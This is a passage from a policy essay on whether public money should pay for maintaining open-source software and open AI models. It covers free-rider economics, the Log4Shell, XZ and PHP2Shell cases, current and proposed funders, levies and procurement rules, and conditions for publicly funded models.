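Talks between the United States and China have not got nearly this far. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America, and it does not concern who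 may publish a model.

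## Should public money pay for maintaining open-source software and models?

Governments have good reason to pay for part of the upkeep of open-source software, because thousands of organisations depend on projects that none of them would fund alone. The case for paying to maintain open models is weaker, since nobody can repair copies that people have already downloaded, and a better model usually appears within months. Public money probably helps open models more when it is spent on the software and tests that many of them share.

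### Why users rarely pay

Suppose 10,000 firms use a free program that costs €100,000 a year to maintain. The upkeep saves each firm €50 a year, or €500,000 in total, so it is worth five times what it costs. But a firm that paid the whole bill would spend €100,000 to save €50.

If the firms split the bill, each would pay €10 and gain €40 overall. A firm that refused to pay would gain even more if the others paid, because they couldn't stop it from using the free program. Collecting €10 from each of 10,000 firms would also use up much of the money raised.

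Now suppose a cloud company also uses the program and saves €150,000 a year. It would gain even if it paid the whole bill, and the small firms would benefit without paying. Something like this happens with Linux, where large companies employ many of the developers. So governments don't need to pay for all open-source software. Their money is most useful for projects with many users who each gain only a little.

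### What open-source software is worth

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, gives the best-known estimate. They used data on the open-source code in companies' products and websites, estimated how long programmers would need to write it, and multiplied the time by typical wages. Writing the most widely used code once would cost $4.15 billion. If each company that uses it had to develop or buy it separately, together they would pay $8.8 trillion (Open Logistics Foundation). Without open-source software, firms would need to spend 3.5 times more on software than they do now (abstract, quoted in Willison 2025).

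The larger figure is about 2,100 times the smaller one because it counts each program once for every firm that uses it. This counting probably overstates what users would lose without open source. Few firms would write their own version of a common program, because some company would write one and sell it to everybody.

The total is also very uncertain. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024), a summary on the blog irvingwb, gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. According to heise online's *Harvard study*, code in one programming language, Go, accounts for more than $5 trillion of the $8.8 trillion. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024) describes the more cautious method of estimating the cost of the work that went into 7.6 million projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. This avoids guessing what firms would do without the software, but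 it can't measure how much they benefit.

These figures are estimates of the software's total value, so they don't measure what another euro of maintenance would achieve. Funders can learn more from the Hoffmann study's finding that about 3,000 programmers, 5% of those studied, created over 93% of the value. Paying each of them €100,000 a year would cost about €300 million annually. Employers already pay many of them for this work, so the funding gap is probably smaller.

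### What neglect has cost

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to keep records of what they do. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw in it, Log4Shell, that let an attacker take over a computer by sending it a short line of text. When the program recorded the text, Log4j fetched the attacker's code and ran it. The feature responsible had been there since 2013. Log4j's maintainers were volunteers, most of whom had other jobs. A US government review board reported in 2022 that one federal department had spent 33,000 hours dealing with the flaw, which is about 18 years of work for one person. The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

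Nobody can show that a paid team would have found the flaw earlier, but the money one department alone spent on emergency work would have paid for many years of careful review.

The XZ case shows more directly what can happen when a maintainer lacks help. XZ Utils is a small compression program that most versions of Linux include, and for years Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone as an unpaid hobby. In 2022 several people, probably under false names, complained online that Collin was too slow, while a contributor called Jia Tan sent useful improvements. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gradually shared control with Jia Tan. In early 2024 Jia Tan published versions with a hidden backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take over many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it in March after noticing that logins on a test machine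 took half a second longer than usual. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux.

With a salary, Collin might have had time to do the work or hire somebody trustworthy. But money alone would not have exposed Jia Tan, and whoever was behind that name was able to spend more than two years gaining Collin's trust.

### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language can be identified. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, that let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in. Researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Government websites across Europe went offline while their operators installed the fixes.

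A PHP developer had noticed one of the flaws in 2024. Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* why it took two years to fix. At first nobody saw a practical way to exploit it, so clearer problems took priority. The security team later drafted several fixes, but one would have broken existing programs, another would have made servers easier to overload, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of extensions. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree for months. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both how the team made decisions and its lack of resources.

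Public money had helped uncover the flaw. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for PHP's first external security audit, and the developer found the flaw while fixing a different problem that the audit had identified. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 findings, 17 of them relevant to security. Because funding was limited, the auditors examined only the most critical parts of the code. *Who Keeps the Web Running?* (Hamerel, 2026) reports that nobody worked on the flaw full-time until researchers showed in summer 2026 that attackers could exploit it.

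An audit is therefore much less useful if nobody has time to act on it. A bigger budget could have paid someone to build and compare all three repairs in 2024, but the team would still have had to choose one. Before giving a project money, a funder could reasonably ask how it settles such disagreements.

The damage seems to have been limited. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, reports that several security companies saw attempted attacks before the fixes came out. The foundation knew of no successful attack before the flaws became public or on any site that had installed the fixes, according to The Kathmandu Post's *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with one full-time staff member, director says* (2026). The podcast episode *PHP2Shell Proved PHP Needs Your Money, with Ben Marks*, from PHP Architect, credits the foundation's existing funding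 with preparing PHP for the emergency. The foundation could still be under-funded, as its director says, because a small paid team that can work through a weekend to respond to a crisis may be too small to prevent one.

### More reports for the same few people

The foundation's only full-time employee is its director, Elizabeth Barron. It also has 14 contractors, who mostly work part-time. Their workload is growing quickly. The number of proposed changes to PHP's code nearly doubled in a year, according to Radar Digital's *PHP Foundation has only one full-time employee* (2026), and the security team disclosed 15 flaws between July and late October.

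AI models produce both useful and useless reports of software flaws. Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team* says AI-generated reports put more pressure on maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a free program that transfers data for billions of devices. He stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 because curl was receiving so many worthless AI-generated reports. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports curl received in 2025 described a real flaw.

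Suppose a maintainer needs two hours to check each report of a flaw. If 100 reports arrive and five are correct, the maintainer spends 200 hours to find five flaws. If better AI tools raise the share of correct reports to half, the maintainer finds 50 flaws in the same 200 hours and has ten times as many to repair. Better models will thus make the reports more useful without necessarily reducing maintainers' work.

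AI can also write many of the repairs. But Hamerel points out that people still have to decide which repair is right and how much disruption to existing programs is acceptable. In the PHP case, the team already had several repairs to choose from. This suggests that funders should now spend less on finding flaws and more on people who know a project well enough to make these decisions.

### Who pays now

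Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency is the best-known public funder. It began in 2022 as the Sovereign Tech Fund and looks for components that are widely used, important and at risk. It also runs a fellowship for maintainers. Groh and Krakenbürger's *The Sovereign Tech Fund* reports that it invested over €23.5 million in more than 60 technologies in its first two years, an average of somewhat under €400,000 each. heise online's *More than funding* reports that the agency had received 500 applications for a total of €114 million, almost five times what it had provided.

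These numbers don't measure whether the software became safer. The agency could find out fairly cheaply by tracking whether the projects it narrowly rejected fix flaws more slowly than the ones it funded.

Project leaders, companies and researchers asked the European Commission to create a similar fund for the whole European Union in a public letter of 8 May, OpenForum Europe's *European Industry and Civil Society Call for Open Source Maintenance Funding* (2026). Tech.eu's *Chronic underfunding of open source software poses strategic risk* (2025) describes the feasibility study behind the idea. The fund would identify the open-source projects the EU most depends on, then pay for their maintenance, security and improvement. The study proposed a budget of at least €350 million over seven years, or about 11 cents a year for each person in the EU. OpenForum Europe discloses that GitHub, which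 Microsoft owns, helped pay for the study and that staff of the German agency advised on it.

The Commission published an open-source strategy in June 2026 as part of *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). Buytaert was pleased that the Commission acknowledged the lack of steady funding. He wrote in *Europe turns to Open Source for independence* that the strategy treats open source mainly as a way to become independent of foreign suppliers, whereas earlier arguments stressed saving money.

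The United States has no equivalent agency. According to FedScoop, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of would let CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, award grants for patching, maintenance and audits. The relevant section of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) covers "designated critical" maintainers, so someone would have to decide which projects count as critical. Congress would also have to fund the grants in a separate spending law.

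Technology companies pay for some maintenance themselves. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, announced a security fund with money from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to myvaultcms (2026), the fund totals $12.5 million. The PHP Foundation (2026) received a grant from it for a new security team. Anthropic also promised $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Project Glasswing in April.

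The PHP grant initially covered six months from about May, so without renewal it would have run out within weeks of the October emergency. In *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026), the team's leader hoped to continue far longer. Six months is very short for a 30-year-old language, because a new engineer may need much of that time to learn how the code works.

| Funder | Money | How it selects projects | Results so far |
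|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign Tech Agency | Over €23.5 million in two years | Applications | More than 60 technologies, including the PHP audit |
| Proposed EU fund | At least €350 million over seven years | A survey of critical software | None yet |
| CISA grants in the June draft | Congress would have to decide | Official designation | None yet |
| Linux Foundation security fund | $12.5 million | Its security programmes choose | A PHP security team, among others |

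### Objections to public funding

Many people think the companies that profit from free software should pay for it. Hamerel wants large companies to contribute in proportion to what they use, and the PHP Foundation has asked corporate users to fund security. Hamerel's own firm, a cooperative of over 80 people that sells PHP services, already sponsors the foundation. Having companies pay would be fairer than charging taxpayers, but they have had decades to do so voluntarily, and the foundation still has only one full-time employee. Governments also run many websites on PHP, so part of any public grant would cover their own share as users.

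Public grants might also displace private donations. Andreoni and Payne found in *Is Crowding Out Due Entirely to Fundraising?* (2011) that government grants to American charities reduced their private income by about 75% of the grant, mainly because the charities did less fundraising. If open-source projects behaved the same way, a €100,000 grant would add only about €25,000 to a project's budget. But a hobby project like XZ had almost no donations to lose, and PHP received a grant from the Linux Foundation a year after its German-funded audit. A funder can reduce the risk by supporting projects with little other income, or by requiring larger projects to match part of the grant.

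Grants may go to projects that are already well known, which is a serious weakness of any fund that waits for applications. A foundation with paid staff can write a good application, while a lone maintainer with a full-time job may never hear of the programme. The proposed EU fund plans to look for critical software itself, which would help, as would small grants with a one-page form.

A more difficult objection is that public funding could give the state influence over projects. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US government security grant. The conditions would have barred it from running any diversity programmes, even with its own money, and the government could have demanded the grant back if the foundation broke them. A government might also want a project to leave in a flaw that it can exploit, or to add a feature that helps the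 police. Because the code is public, other developers can check for such changes, but the XZ backdoor shows that a skilled attacker can hide one. Projects are safer if they have several funders and if the agency that pays for repairs has no role in spying.

Private funding also gives the funder influence. An AI company that funds security work has an interest in showing that its models help defenders, and it can stop paying when its priorities change.

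### Grants, levies and procurement rules

A grant is the simplest way to pay maintainers. A levy, such as a small charge on software sales, would instead make the companies that use open-source code pay for it. In the invented example, a compulsory €10 from each firm would solve the problem, since no firm could refuse and leave the others to pay. The charge would have to be part of a tax that firms already pay, or collecting it would cost too much. Working out who uses which code would be easier than before, because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to list the main components in their products.

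Governments can also support maintenance through their own purchasing. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* puts public procurement in the EU at about €2 trillion a year. One euro in every 100,000 would come to €20 million, nearly as much as the German agency invested in its first two years. Contracts could also require suppliers to repair the open-source components they use and offer the repairs to the original projects. American agencies could start with the open-source components they already run, which CISA has told them to track, according to Paubox's *CISA releases open source security guidance for federal agencies* (2026).

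| Method | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Taxpayers | Can reach a neglected project quickly | Depends on yearly budgets and on who applies |
| Levy | Companies that sell or use software | No company can leave the cost to others | Someone still has to distribute the money |
| Procurement rule | Public buyers, through higher prices | Uses money governments already spend | Misses software that governments don't buy |

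A levy is the fairest way to raise the money in the long run, but it needs a new tax and years of negotiation. Grants can start at once, and a government could later pay for them from a levy. Procurement rules would also help, but probably not much for a small component several steps removed from anything a ministry buys.

### What upkeep means for a model

Software users also fail to install fixes. Bruno Ferreira writes in Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* that many services run old, unsupported versions of PHP. But website owners have a good reason to install a PHP fix, because it protects their own sites. A fix that makes an open model refuse to help with attacks protects other people. The users who most need to install it are those who want to attack somebody, and they will keep the old copy.

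Many other faults hurt the user. If a model gives a clinic the wrong dose for a medicine, for example, the clinic will want the corrected version. Upkeep in these cases works much as it does for software, though retraining needs more checking. Public money for this upkeep could be worthwhile when hospitals or schools rely on a model whose developer has moved on to a newer one.

| What needs upkeep | Work for maintainers | Effect on copies already downloaded |
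|---|---|---|
| Software that runs models, such as vLLM | Fix flaws and support new models | Protects users who update, whichever model they run |
| Mistakes that harm the user | Retrain, test and publish a new version | Helps users who switch |
| Weak refusals | Retrain and publish a new version | Little, because misusers keep the old copy |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Repeat them as attackers' methods improve | None directly, but hosts and defenders get a warning |

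Public money is best spent on maintaining the programs that run models and on testing published models. One such program can run many models, and it stays useful when a new model replaces an old one. Tests of other companies' published models lead to few products that a company can sell, so nobody else has much reason to pay for them. Paying to keep a frontier model up to date would be poor value, because most users will soon leave it for a better one.

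The Centre for Future Generations makes the related complaint that much of Europe's public money for AI goes to computing and training, and comparatively little to protecting society from misuse. It also thinks governments invest too little in safeguards that survive changes to a model's weights.

### Publicly funded models

Governments can also pay for new models. The largest European example so far is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, published with the national supercomputing centre in September 2025. They released its weights, training code and data, and documented its training. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens in over 1,000 languages. That took roughly 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the level at which the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk.

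Apertus also has an unusual form of upkeep. The team can't remove people's personal data from the published weights when they request it. It therefore planned to offer a filter that blocks such data in the model's answers, and advised users to check for an updated version every six months. This works for organisations that want to obey privacy law, but anyone else can ignore it.

In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation, a government agency that funds research, promised $75 million for open models for science, and Nvidia added $77 million. The money goes to a project led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit whose OLMo models passed the Open Source Initiative's test. The $152 million has to last five years and is less than the estimated computing cost of Llama 3.1 alone, so the project can't keep pace with the most advanced models.

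A publicly funded model may not need to match the strongest models. Landay argues in Stanford HAI's August article that universities should build fully open models because they can plan beyond the next product and publish work for others to check. Landay works for a university institute that would benefit, but the argument is sound for research. A scientist studying how training data affects a model's behaviour can learn more from Apertus or OLMo than from Kimi K3, although K3 is far stronger.

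Politicians usually have a different aim, which is to compete with China. The November report by two House committee chairs (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) called for American open models, partly because none was competitive on both price and performance. It compares Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove, costing taxpayers billions. Less than two weeks later, Amazon released Ergo, which narrowed the gap and was built without a public programme. Ergo still trailed Moonshot's best model by about three months, but its release is a reason to check what companies will do anyway before spending public money on a rival to Chinese models.

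Congress is also considering the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which a House subcommittee passed on 1 September. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would direct the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from using American open models and develop policies to encourage their use. The department would also assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards and help with biological weapons, and publish a comparison with American models.

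The announcement doesn't mention money for training or maintaining models, so the bill would mainly promote models that companies have already built. Its comparison of American and foreign models would cover adoption, cost, capabilities and performance but not safeguards, although a criminal can misuse an American open model as easily as a foreign one. Adding safeguards would cost little and give the public a much better idea of what each release allows.

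### What a funder can ask for

A government that pays for a model can set conditions on whether and how its developer publishes it. This gives the public some control without a new licensing law and avoids most of the free-speech problem, because a developer that dislikes the conditions can look for money elsewhere.

A funder can also set conditions before training begins, in time for the developer to filter the data, while a regulator may first see a model when it is nearly finished. These conditions could include tests of a version without safeguards, a closed trial period, and a promise to deal with reported faults for several years. A separate body should judge the tests, since officials who paid for a model will want it to look like a success.

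The Centre for Future Generations suggests that Europe's publicly supported AI computing centres, the AI Factories, should favour applicants who plan to publish their models openly. That would encourage open release before anyone knew how dangerous a model was. It would be better to promise open projects the computing time but make publication of the weights depend on the results of safety tests.

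So far such conditions have hardly mattered for safety, because publicly funded models have been well behind the frontier. They would matter more if the EU's planned Frontier AI Initiative, which the centre also mentions, produced a model as capable as the best private ones. Institutions that answer to voters could then decide whether to publish it, and a citizens' panel could advise on how much risk to accept. Funding would also give the public a say in what developers build, which a power to block releases can't do. For example, it could pay for a model for a language with few speakers.

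But conditions bind only those who accept the money. Moonshot and Amazon don't need a European grant, and contributing €2 million to a training run that costs €200 million would give the funder very little influence. So although funding can improve the supply of open models, it can't stop a private company from publishing a dangerous one.

Governments should be especially careful about using maintenance grants to control which models are published. If a government funded vLLM on condition that it block banned models, anyone could remove the check and share the altered version within a day, because vLLM is open source. Ordinary users would have reason to distrust the official version, and the maintainers would have to spend part of the grant enforcing the ban instead of fixing flaws.
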